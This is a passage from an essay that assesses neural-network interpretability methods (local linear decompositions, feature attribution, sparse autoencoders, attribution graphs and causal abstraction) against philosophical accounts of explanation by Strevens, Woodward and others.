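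In the larger-of-two network, one such generalisation is that the output is never lower than either input. Whenever *x*₁ exceeds 2, the output therefore does too, whatever *x*₂ is. The disjunction combines two cases of this generalisation, one for each input, so on Hall's approach it is reasonable to stop at "*x*₁ exceeds 2". However, nobody could discover the generalisation from the local map at (3, 1). They would need to know how the network treats other inputs before they could say which details mattered for this one.

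### Keeping only the largest terms

People often shorten a decomposition by keeping only its largest contributions. Since Golden found that a few singular values dominate each matrix, one could likewise keep only the leading singular vectors. Like abstraction, this shortens the account, but it selects terms by size rather than by whether the result depends on them.

At (101, 100), the first unit of the larger-of-two network outputs 1, the second outputs 100, and the network returns 101. Suppose an alarm sounds if the output exceeds 100. The second unit supplies 99 per cent of the output, but the alarm would not have sounded without the 1 from the first unit. Similarly, a small contribution can easily determine a language model's most probable next word, because that is the word with the highest score, and the two highest scores may be large and almost equal.

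Singular values can mislead in the same way. Suppose they are 10 and 1, and the input's components along the corresponding input directions are 0.1 and 5. The first piece then adds a vector of length 1 to the output and the second adds one of length 5, so keeping only the first would discard most of the output.

Thresholding can be a genuine abstraction if it comes with a bound on what it leaves out. Suppose the ten largest contributions to a score add up to 5, and each of the other hundred is between -0.02 and 0.02. Together the small ones can subtract at most 2, so the score is at least 3. This entails that the score exceeded 2, but not that it exceeded 4. The bound is less specific than the exact values of the small contributions, as Strevens's third step requires. Anyone who drops the small terms without a bound is in effect assuming that they add up to zero.

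Strevens allows an explanation to leave out small difference-makers if doing so makes it more general. For example, the other planets slightly affect the exact orbit of Mars, but Strevens suggests omitting them. Potochnik quotes Strevens as holding that such factors "literally make no contribution to our understanding". Potochnik disagrees, because someone may ask why Mars has its exact orbit given the pull of the sun, and the answer is the other planets. A reviewer who asks why a model produced one word rather than a close rival is asking this kind of question.

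Even Strevens's exception does not cover a truncated detached Jacobian. Leaving the other planets out of the account of Mars makes it less accurate but more general. Truncating the matrix also makes it less accurate, but the gates are still fixed at their values for one input, so the result is shorter without being more general. The leading directions might also work on other inputs, but showing that would need separate evidence.

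### Does every output have a short kernel?

In the kairetic account, a kernel need not be short. If a result depends on every detail of a computation, the kernel includes every detail. In a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024), Strevens discusses when high-level facts are enough. A behaviour is "semi-detached" if we can predict it accurately from high-level difference-makers alone.

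Whether a particular rabbit dies depends on where a particular fox is, but over many encounters these accidents tend to cancel out. Ecologists can therefore often explain much about how fox and rabbit populations change using only the number of animals and their rates of birth, death and predation.

Such details don't always cancel out in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A small pattern called the glider travels across the grid forever if it meets nothing. Another small pattern, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 generations to settle and leaves 116 cells switched on, including those in six gliders. Changing a single cell can produce a very different outcome.

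We have to test a given network to learn which of these it resembles, and the answer may vary between outputs. On its own, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small kept most of the right name's lead over the wrong one, so most of the detail in the other 118 heads probably made little difference to which name scored higher, at least on average.

Strevens counts a high-level model as accurate even if it is occasionally completely wrong. That tolerance is harmless for someone studying rabbits, but much less acceptable for someone deciding whether to release a neural network, because the rare cases in which the high-level model fails may be the dangerous ones.

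### Causes and backups

Suppose the sultan's mother had been standing by with a second cannonball and would have broken the jar if the prince had missed. The jar would then have broken even without the prince's throw, but the throw still caused it to break. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens solves this by requiring a factor to be indispensable to only one set of true conditions that entails the event. The set that describes the prince's throw need not mention the mother, and without the throw it no longer entails that the jar breaks.

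This helps with the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them hardly reduced the model's lead for the right name, because other heads compensated. One true account of the computation states what the Name Movers contributed and that the other heads did not cancel it. This account entails that "Mary" came out ahead, but no longer does so if the Name Movers' contribution is left out. The Name Movers therefore count as difference-makers, even though the model could have favored "Mary" without them.

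Hall objects that a backup can pass the same test. In Hall's example, neuron C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. Neuron A fires at the same time as C and would have made E fire through B, but C inhibits B. Intuitively, E fired because of C, and A was only a backup. But given how the neurons are connected, if A fires, E fires whether or not C does. So "A fired" and the facts about the connections together entail that E fires, and the entailment fails without "A fired".

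Strevens could reply that this derivation is not causal. Hall answers that A may well have some causal influence on E, perhaps by changing the color in which E fires. In that case, he says, the derivation meets Strevens's definition of causal entailment.

The second network for computing the larger of two numbers, ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(−*x*₁), has the same structure as Hall's neurons. At (5, 3), *x*₁ passes through the second unit and the output is 5. The first unit receives 3 − 5 = −2, so *x*₁ keeps it off. If *x*₁ had been 0, the first unit would have output 3, and the network's output would still have exceeded 2. "*x*₁ exceeds 2" and "*x*₂ exceeds 2" therefore both entail an output above 2, even though *x*₂ was only a backup.

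The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Strevens can exclude backups only if the actual and backup processes are not neighbours. In this network we can lower *x*₁ gradually from 5 to 0 without the output falling below 3, so closeness alone does not separate the two processes. Hall's own solution is again to classify processes by type. The chain from C to E resembles many other cases of one neuron making another fire, whereas A's influence on E does not, however strong it is.

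An exact local decomposition is useful here because it records what happened in the actual run. It shows that the first unit was off and attributes the whole output of 5 to *x*₁. But it has to keep the layers separate, because the original larger-of-two network has the same combined map at (5, 3). In that network, *x*₂ passes through a unit that outputs 3, which is enough by itself to exceed 2. Language models seem to contain many backups, so Hall's objection is a practical problem for anyone who looks for difference-makers by entailment alone.

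### What the procedure leaves open

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens does not say how to measure generality, cohesion and accuracy, or how to weigh them against one another. The same problem arises in the original larger-of-two network if we stop treating its weights as given. At (3, 1) the third unit is off, so its output weight could be any number, provided that *x*₂ is not negative. Alternatively, *x*₂ could be any number up to 3, provided that this weight is −1. We can leave out either the weight's value or the lower limit on *x*₂, but not both, and it is not obvious which choice is more general. Researchers could define a measure, such as the share of likely inputs that a condition covers, but they would have to decide which inputs are likely.

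Strevens's reliance on fundamental physics also fits networks badly. Two kinds of chip can run the same network by different physical processes, so an explanation in terms of units has to treat the chip as a black box. Strevens accepts such explanations but considers them inferior to those that include the physical detail. Potochnik replies that biologists constantly use properties such as camouflage and fitness, which can have very different physical bases, and that leaving the physics in the background can improve an explanation. Potochnik's position is easier to accept for networks, because an auditor who asks why the bank refused an applicant would learn nothing useful from the voltages in a chip unless the chip was faulty.

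A kernel also depends on how someone describes the event to be explained. Strevens distinguishes the breaking of a jar from the "concrete event", which includes the path of every shard. Nearly every physical influence makes a difference to the concrete event. Similarly, if an overseer asks why a language model produced one exact output embedding, almost no detail of the computation can be dropped. More can be dropped if the overseer asks only why the next word was "most".

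Strevens can reply that this does not make explanation a matter of taste, because once someone has fixed the question, what made a difference does not depend on anyone's interests. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, counts his account among those on which some high-level explanations are objectively better than more detailed ones. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start instead from what a speaker conveys to a listener, and argue that familiar explanatory virtues follow from that.

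Someone has to choose whether to explain the applicant's score or the bank's refusal, and the choice can favour one party. With her income held at 40,000, the kernel for her exact score of −1 contains her exact debt of 20,000. The kernel for the refusal contains only the fact that she owed more than about 17,800. If the bank chose to explain the score, its explanation would pass Strevens's test, but she would not learn from it that paying off 2,300 would have been enough for approval.

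## What does the decomposition say about inputs it was not computed on?

The applicant who scored −1 wants to know what would have raised her score. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation must answer questions of this kind by showing how the outcome would have differed if the facts it cites had been different. This requirement is hard for an exact local decomposition to meet, because the decomposition is guaranteed to be correct only at the input it was computed on.

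### Being right about more than the actual case

In Woodward's definition, which Buijsman applies to AI, an explanation combines the actual value of a variable with a generalisation that links the variable to the outcome. Together they must give the actual outcome. The generalisation must also correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value of the variable. Taking birth control pills therefore doesn't explain why John Jones did not become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

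The changes that matter are interventions, which alter one variable and affect the outcome only through it. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water it gets. Watering it with a high-pressure hose that damages it would not be an intervention on the amount of water. Similarly, deleting a word from a language model's prompt also moves every later word forward, so the effect may come from the new positions. Swapping the word for another with the same number of tokens avoids this.

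A generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it stays correct after the intervention. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, a generalisation gives a deeper explanation when it is invariant under a wider range of interventions. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring is overstretched. The law of gravitation is invariant under a far wider range of interventions.

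An explanation is deeper in this sense when it shows more about how the outcome would change under different conditions, not when it applies to more systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference by joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases. The combined law covers more systems than Boyle's law, but it adds nothing about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

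A fixed gate is a constant where a formula is needed, like the 4.9 in Galileo's law that an object falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. The 4.9 depends on the Earth's mass and radius, and Newton's theory replaces it with a formula that also works on Mars. Dropping a stone from a higher window hardly changes the 4.9, but changing the applicant's debt changes her multiplier, so her list is reliable only for changes in income. With an income of 50,000 and the same debt, it correctly gives 5 − 5 = 0, which is enough for approval.

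If depth is measured by reach, the range of inputs an account is right about, then the deepest account of a network would be its full formula, which is right about every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Franklin-Hall and Weslake, who argue that Woodward's account always favours the most detailed explanation. Reach therefore can't be the only thing that makes an explanation good, but it is still a fair way to compare local accounts, because they are all about equally detailed.

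### Three local accounts compared

The network that returns the larger of its two inputs has the local map (1, 0) at (3, 1). If *x*₁ rises to 4, the map correctly gives 4. If *x*₂ rises to 2 while *x*₁ stays at 3, the map correctly gives 3. But if *x*₂ rises to 5, the map still gives 3 and the network returns 5. The map is reliable as long as *x*₂ does not exceed *x*₁, and in this network anyone can work out that limit from the weights.

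Swish has no such region. At *x* = 2 it has two natural linear descriptions: the frozen map, which multiplies *x* by 0.881, and the tangent, which has a slope of 1.091.

| Input | Swish | Frozen map | Ordinary tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

Both accounts are exact at 2, but at 3 the frozen map's error is about 40 times as large as the tangent's. Being exact at 2 therefore doesn't show which account will be more accurate nearby. The frozen map has the wrong slope, so it underestimates the effect of even a tiny change by about 19 per cent, whereas the tangent's percentage error shrinks towards zero as the change gets smaller.

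The tangent has this advantage only near the point. At −2 both accounts are badly wrong, but the frozen map is closer. At 0 the frozen map is exactly right, because any multiple of 0 is 0. It therefore meets Woodward's minimal condition by giving the correct output for another input, one whose output differs from that at the original point.

To exclude such cases, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that a generalisation must hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values. Their example is a version of Galileo's law altered to hold for a few chosen heights but fail in between, which they compare to a broken watch that is right twice a day. The frozen map fails the requirement because it is right at exactly two inputs, 0 and 2. The tangent is not strictly correct in a neighbourhood either, but Woodward's definition allows approximate truth. The frozen map's output is also approximately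 right very close to 2, but its prediction of how much the output changes is not, and answering a "what if" question requires that prediction.

The frozen map does even worse on normalisation. Because it holds the divisor fixed, it predicts that doubling RMSNorm's input will double the output, but the output stays the same, as the tangent predicts.

The tangent would also have been a better guide for the applicant. At her income and debt, each 1,000 of debt she pays off raises her score by 0.45. The tangent predicts that paying off 3,000 would bring her score to +0.35, which is exactly right, while her list predicts −0.25 and another refusal. The tangent is wrong if she changes both her income and her debt. With an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000, she would score 5, but the tangent predicts 4.5 and the list 2.5.

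A region-exact map predicts the effects of small input changes exactly, an ordinary tangent predicts them approximately, and a point-exact map may be wrong about even the smallest. However, the tangent leaves a constant that belongs to no input, as in Oh and Schuler's method. A straight line that matches both the value and the slope of Swish at 2 must include such a constant. A reviewer who wants to divide the output among the inputs and also predict the effects of small changes therefore needs both the point-exact map and the tangent.

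### How far does a region extend?

The usefulness of a region-exact map depends on the size of its region. In a network with two inputs and one layer of ReLU units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. With *n* units, these lines divide the plane into at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions. Three units can produce up to seven regions, although the larger-of-two network has only four.

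The maximum number of regions grows quickly. With ten inputs, a single layer of 100 units can produce up to about 19 trillion. This is a geometric limit, and a trained network may have far fewer.

For a particular input, the distance to the nearest boundary matters more than the number of regions. The distance to a unit's boundary is the absolute value of the number the unit receives, divided by the length of its weight vector. At (3, 1), the first unit receives 2 and its weights, (1, −1), have length √2, so its boundary is about 1.41 away. At (3, 2.9), it is only 0.07 away. The map is (1, 0) and the contributions are 3 and 0 at both points, but the decomposition at (3, 1) holds for 20 times the distance.

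The same calculation works in deeper networks. Within a region, each unit's input is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant, so the slope of that function replaces the weights. The smallest distance over all units is how far one can move in any direction before leaving the region. The map may apply beyond that distance, because neighbouring regions can share a map, as they do on either side of *x*₂ = 0, the closest boundary to (3, 1). Anyone who presents a region-exact decomposition as an explanation could easily report this distance with it.

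### Changing the words of a prompt

No such distance exists for a transformer. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden writes that the matrices will be "extremely different" a short distance away in embedding space. The paper does not measure how quickly they change. A single gate may change slowly, but the effects of many gates can build up over the layers. As a rough illustration, a 1 per cent error in the signal's strength at each of 28 layers, always in the same direction, would compound to about 32 per cent.

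Golden replies that this matters less for language models because their inputs are tokens. Only certain points in embedding space correspond to tokens, so there is little reason to explore the points in between. This is a fair answer about tiny changes in an embedding, but overseers rarely ask about those. They ask what the model would have done if the prompt had contained a different word, which is usually a large change in the embedding.

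If the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John becomes "Mary", the prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer changes to "John". In GPT-2 small, the repeated name changes where the Name Mover heads attend. With attention frozen at its values for the original sentence, these heads would still attend to the first "Mary" and copy it. The frozen map would therefore probably favour "Mary" in both sentences, although it is exact for the original.

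The ordinary tangent is not meant for changes this large either, but researchers have tested it on smaller changes to a model's activations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares a transformer layer's response with the one its Jacobian predicts, and finds an error of around 5 per cent for small perturbations. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses tangents of successive layers to calculate how to push a model's activations towards a target. In ten test runs, the activations stayed within the error bound the paper derives. Both results support using tangents for small changes to activations, but neither shows that a tangent predicts the effect of changing a word.

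The steering paper also samples Jacobians at random in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and finds that their singular values have very similar profiles. The local maps could still differ from one input to another, because singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts but not in which directions. For example, the larger-of-two network's maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a single singular value of 1, but they respond to different input coordinates. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies a tool that averages Jacobians over many prompts, likewise cautions that a Jacobian describes the effects of perturbations only near the point where it was computed.

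### Can a matrix from one phrase work on another?

Golden did apply the matrices to new inputs, in a pilot study of steering. The steering phrase was "The Golden Gate", which the models complete with "Bridge". Golden computed the detached Jacobian for this phrase up to a middle layer, multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated phrase, and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer:

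new activations = *λ* × (the model's own activations) + (1 − *λ*) × (Golden Gate matrix × new embeddings)

The number *λ* sets how much of the model's own computation remains. The later layers then ran as usual.

Golden reports one example for each of three models. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, given a sentence about visiting New York, wrote about a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B, asked about Arizona, described a trail with a similar name in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes these results as confirmation that the matrices capture meaning.

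Three examples can show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs. Golden also reports no comparison with a matrix from an unrelated phrase or with the simpler method of adding a fixed vector to the activations. The second comparison matters because the matrices Golden measured for whole models were close to rank one, which means they turn almost any input into a multiple of the same output direction. If the middle-layer matrices are similar, multiplying by them is much like adding a fixed "bridge" vector, and the three examples would reveal little about how a matrix's output depends on its input.

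The pilot also doesn't test counterfactual reach. That test would apply the Golden Gate matrix to the new phrase and check whether it reproduces the model's unsteered output. Without steering, Llama wrote about the Grand Canyon and did not mention a bridge. The matrix changed the text because its output differed from the model's own, so it was useful for intervention but would have predicted the model's behavior poorly.

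### A theorem about attributions

People often use contributions to answer "what if" questions. One team used SHAP to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such conclusions do not follow in general.

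The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. If a model's output is a sum of one function per input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour near the actual input with linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

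The idea of the proof can be seen with one input, whose actual value is 3 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness requires its contribution to be *f*(3) − *f*(0). If the model rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and keeps rising, the contribution is 1. If the model instead rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 1 at 3 and keeps falling, the contribution is still 1, but raising the input from 3 now lowers the output. Changing a model's value at 0 can also give the input any contribution, even if the model stays the same near 3. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs by allowing the same construction for each.

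Anyone who sees only the contribution therefore can't tell the rising model from the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that uses the contribution to decide whether the output rises or falls. The test's worst-case chance of being right about rising models and its worst-case chance of being right about falling ones add up to at most 1, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

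Errors also arise outside the worst cases, which may never occur in practice. Even in a very simple family of models, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the contribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time under the paper's conditions. The paper also reports experiments on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, the experiments tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. The changes covered up to 10 per cent of an input's range in each direction.

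SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images, so completeness is not the only obstacle. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so a gradient remains informative farther from the input where it was computed.

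Switching to another method of the same kind is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. This is because equally good models can rely on different inputs, so the result does not directly concern the decomposition of one given network.

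### Does the theorem cover frozen gates?

For a ReLU network without biases, the local map gives the same contributions as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, because the slopes stay the same along the whole line from zero to the input. The decomposition is therefore complete and linear, but the theorem does not apply to it because these networks are not rich enough. Their output scales with their input, so it can't rise and then fall along that line. Dividing an input's contribution by the input's value, if that is not zero, gives the true slope, which correctly predicts the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is always enough to determine whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided the changes are small enough.

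The theorem doesn't directly cover a transformer with frozen gates either. It concerns methods whose results depend only on the function, the baseline and the input, whereas the bank could get +4 and −5 or +8 and −9 from the same function, depending on how the function is written. The proof also works by changing the model far from the input, which would not affect contributions computed from the gates at that input.

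Frozen gates have the same weakness for a simpler reason. In the function *x*(3 − *x*), we can treat 3 − *x* as a gate. At *x* = 2 the gate equals 1, so this function has the same frozen map, 1, and the same contribution, 2, as the function *x*. If the input rises to 2.5, *x* rises to 2.5, but *x*(3 − *x*) falls to 1.25 because the gate falls to 0.5. The two functions respond differently to even the smallest change in input. Their ordinary slopes at *x* = 2, which are 1 and −1, show this difference, but their frozen maps do not.

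Bilodeau and colleagues point out that one can always answer "what if" questions by running the model on changed inputs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1 per cent in the output at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. A reviewer who only wants to know how one different word would have affected the next token needs a single run, which is more reliable than any of the local accounts.

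But for Buijsman, a correct answer about one changed input contributes to an explanation only if it suggests a generalisation that covers both cases. Buijsman describes an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Those comparisons suggest that yellow led to the mistake, but they don't show whether the classifier would make it with any yellow object or only when yellow fills most of the picture.

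## Do features and circuits explain more by being less exact?

The statement "this classifier takes large areas of yellow for bananas", if true, would cover the dragonfly picture and many others, while leaving out almost everything the network computed. Researchers look for similar statements about language models in terms of features and circuits. Features are directions or units in a network's activations that represent one property of the input, and circuits are subsets of a network's parts that carry out one task. Researchers want these descriptions to hold for many inputs, and accept that the descriptions will reproduce the network only approximately. An exact local decomposition reproduces the network exactly, but only at or near one input.

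### How researchers find features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to undo this. It rebuilds the activations at one point in a model as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

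activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *aₙdₙ*

Each direction *d* is a feature, and the number *a* in front of it measures how active the feature is on the current input. The training method keeps nearly all of these numbers at zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used dictionaries with four times as many features as activations to rebuild, but allowed only 64 to be active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and looking at which next words it makes more likely.

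Like an autoencoder, a transcoder uses a dictionary of features, but it reproduces what an MLP layer does to its input instead of rebuilding activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layer with the transcoder. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

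### Measuring what goes missing

Loss is usually measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, they used 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, and the error was 21.7 per cent. Transcoders trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, leave about 20 to 30 per cent of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

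Researchers can reduce the loss by giving up some generality. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on text from a single domain explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones for the same models. Larger dictionaries also reduce the loss, but perhaps only up to a point. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that the part of the error that a linear function of the activations can't predict stays roughly constant as dictionaries grow.

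A high score can also hide a large loss. In the middle layers of many language models, a few very large activations put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. Suppose the variance is 999 along this direction and 1 in all the others combined. An autoencoder that reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance leaves only 0.33 out of 1,000 unexplained, so it scores 99.97 per cent. Delisle and Tan found that their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

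The dominant direction also makes arbitrary features look important. An autoencoder can rebuild the activations (10, 0) as 10 × (1, 0), but also as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6). Both versions are exact and use few features. In the second version, removing either feature cuts the 10 to 5 and changes the 0 to 3.75 or −3.75, so each feature seems important to the model.

Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders repeatedly from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage removing them did. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries, the share of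 features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. As with exact decompositions, then, there can be several equally accurate ways to divide the same thing into features.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built an artificial test with known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. On real activations, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. For interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. For editing a model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The trained features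 may still be meaningful, but these scores are poor evidence that they are.

Researchers can also measure the loss by running a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts, excluding cases where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on its own set of prompts, so the figures are not comparable.

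The loss is easier to see in pictures. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. The overall composition, object placement and style stayed the same, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Such a replacement could help explain why a picture has a street sign on the left, but probably not why one letter on the sign is wrong.

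### Attribution graphs are exact for one prompt

An attribution graph combines general features with an exact local decomposition. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder trained in advance.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP layer.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for this prompt.
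4. Calculate how much each token embedding, active feature and error term contributes to every later feature and to the next-token scores.

After the third step, the rewritten model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The total signal reaching a feature in the graph is exactly the sum of its incoming contributions. If an earlier feature with an activation of 2 connects to a later one with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. If an error term also contributes −0.5, the later feature receives 2.5 in total.

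One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from there to "DAG". The graph is much easier to read than a matrix with millions of entries, but it is incomplete, partly because the researchers prune it. In another acronym example, cutting the graph from 236 to 55 nodes lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from error terms.

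Features can carry over to other prompts, unlike anything in an exact local decomposition. The clearest evidence that some do comes from addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which feeds features for answers ending in 5. This connection helps explain the answer to 36 + 59 and also applies to 16 + 79.

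Other features are less general than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. So a larger transcoder, which reconstructs the model more accurately, can make it harder to describe several prompts in the same terms. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs for concepts such as toxicity instead of next tokens. Graphs for different prompts differed at the periphery but shared a core of features.

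Like other methods that freeze attention, attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns through features as well.

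A graph that matches the model exactly on a prompt may still respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the rewritten model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point. But a Taylor approximation gets the response to a tiny change right, and the rewritten model may not, because its attention is frozen. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over many layers the differences grew much larger. Still, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which researchers still have to test on the model itself.

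### When is a simplified account true of a network?

A simplified account need not be wrong about anything. Causal abstraction is a standard for when a high-level description, such as an algorithm, correctly describes a more detailed system. It requires a translation from the system's states to the algorithm's, and a matching translation for interventions. Intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, for every intervention *i* that the translation covers,

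*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*)),

where *L* is the detailed system, *H* is the algorithm, *τ* translates states and *ω* translates interventions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. For instance, two different shapes and two different faces call for "yes". A simple circuit does this with three equality checks. The first two test whether each pair matches, and the third tests whether those two results are the same.

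A small ReLU network can do the same task with inputs of 0 or 1. Its first four units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃). The first two units are equal only if the first pair matches, and the other two are equal only if the second pair matches. Let *a* be the sum of the first two units and *b* the sum of the other two. Later layers compute

*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

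and an output of 0 means "yes". The table shows what happens at the input (1, 1, 0, 1) if someone then changes the result for the first pair.

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | match | mismatch | no |
| Network | units 0 and 0 | units 0 and 1 | *y* = 0.01, so no |
| Circuit, first result set to "mismatch" | mismatch | mismatch | yes |
| Network, first two units set to 1 and 0 | units 1 and 0 | units 0 and 1 | *y* = 0, so yes |

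The circuit and the network agree before and after the intervention. The circuit omits much of the network, including a whole layer and the difference between the unit values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both count as a mismatch. But it is correct for all 16 inputs and for interventions on its intermediate results. An explanation can therefore omit detail without being inaccurate, although in practice sparse autoencoders and transcoders omit detail and also introduce errors.

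Trained networks rarely match a circuit this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which researchers could not match the circuit's variables to separate sets of units until they rotated the activations at one layer, that is, described the same activations with different axes. Causal abstraction allows such a change of variables before the matching, but deciding how much freedom to allow is a serious problem.

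### Any algorithm in any network

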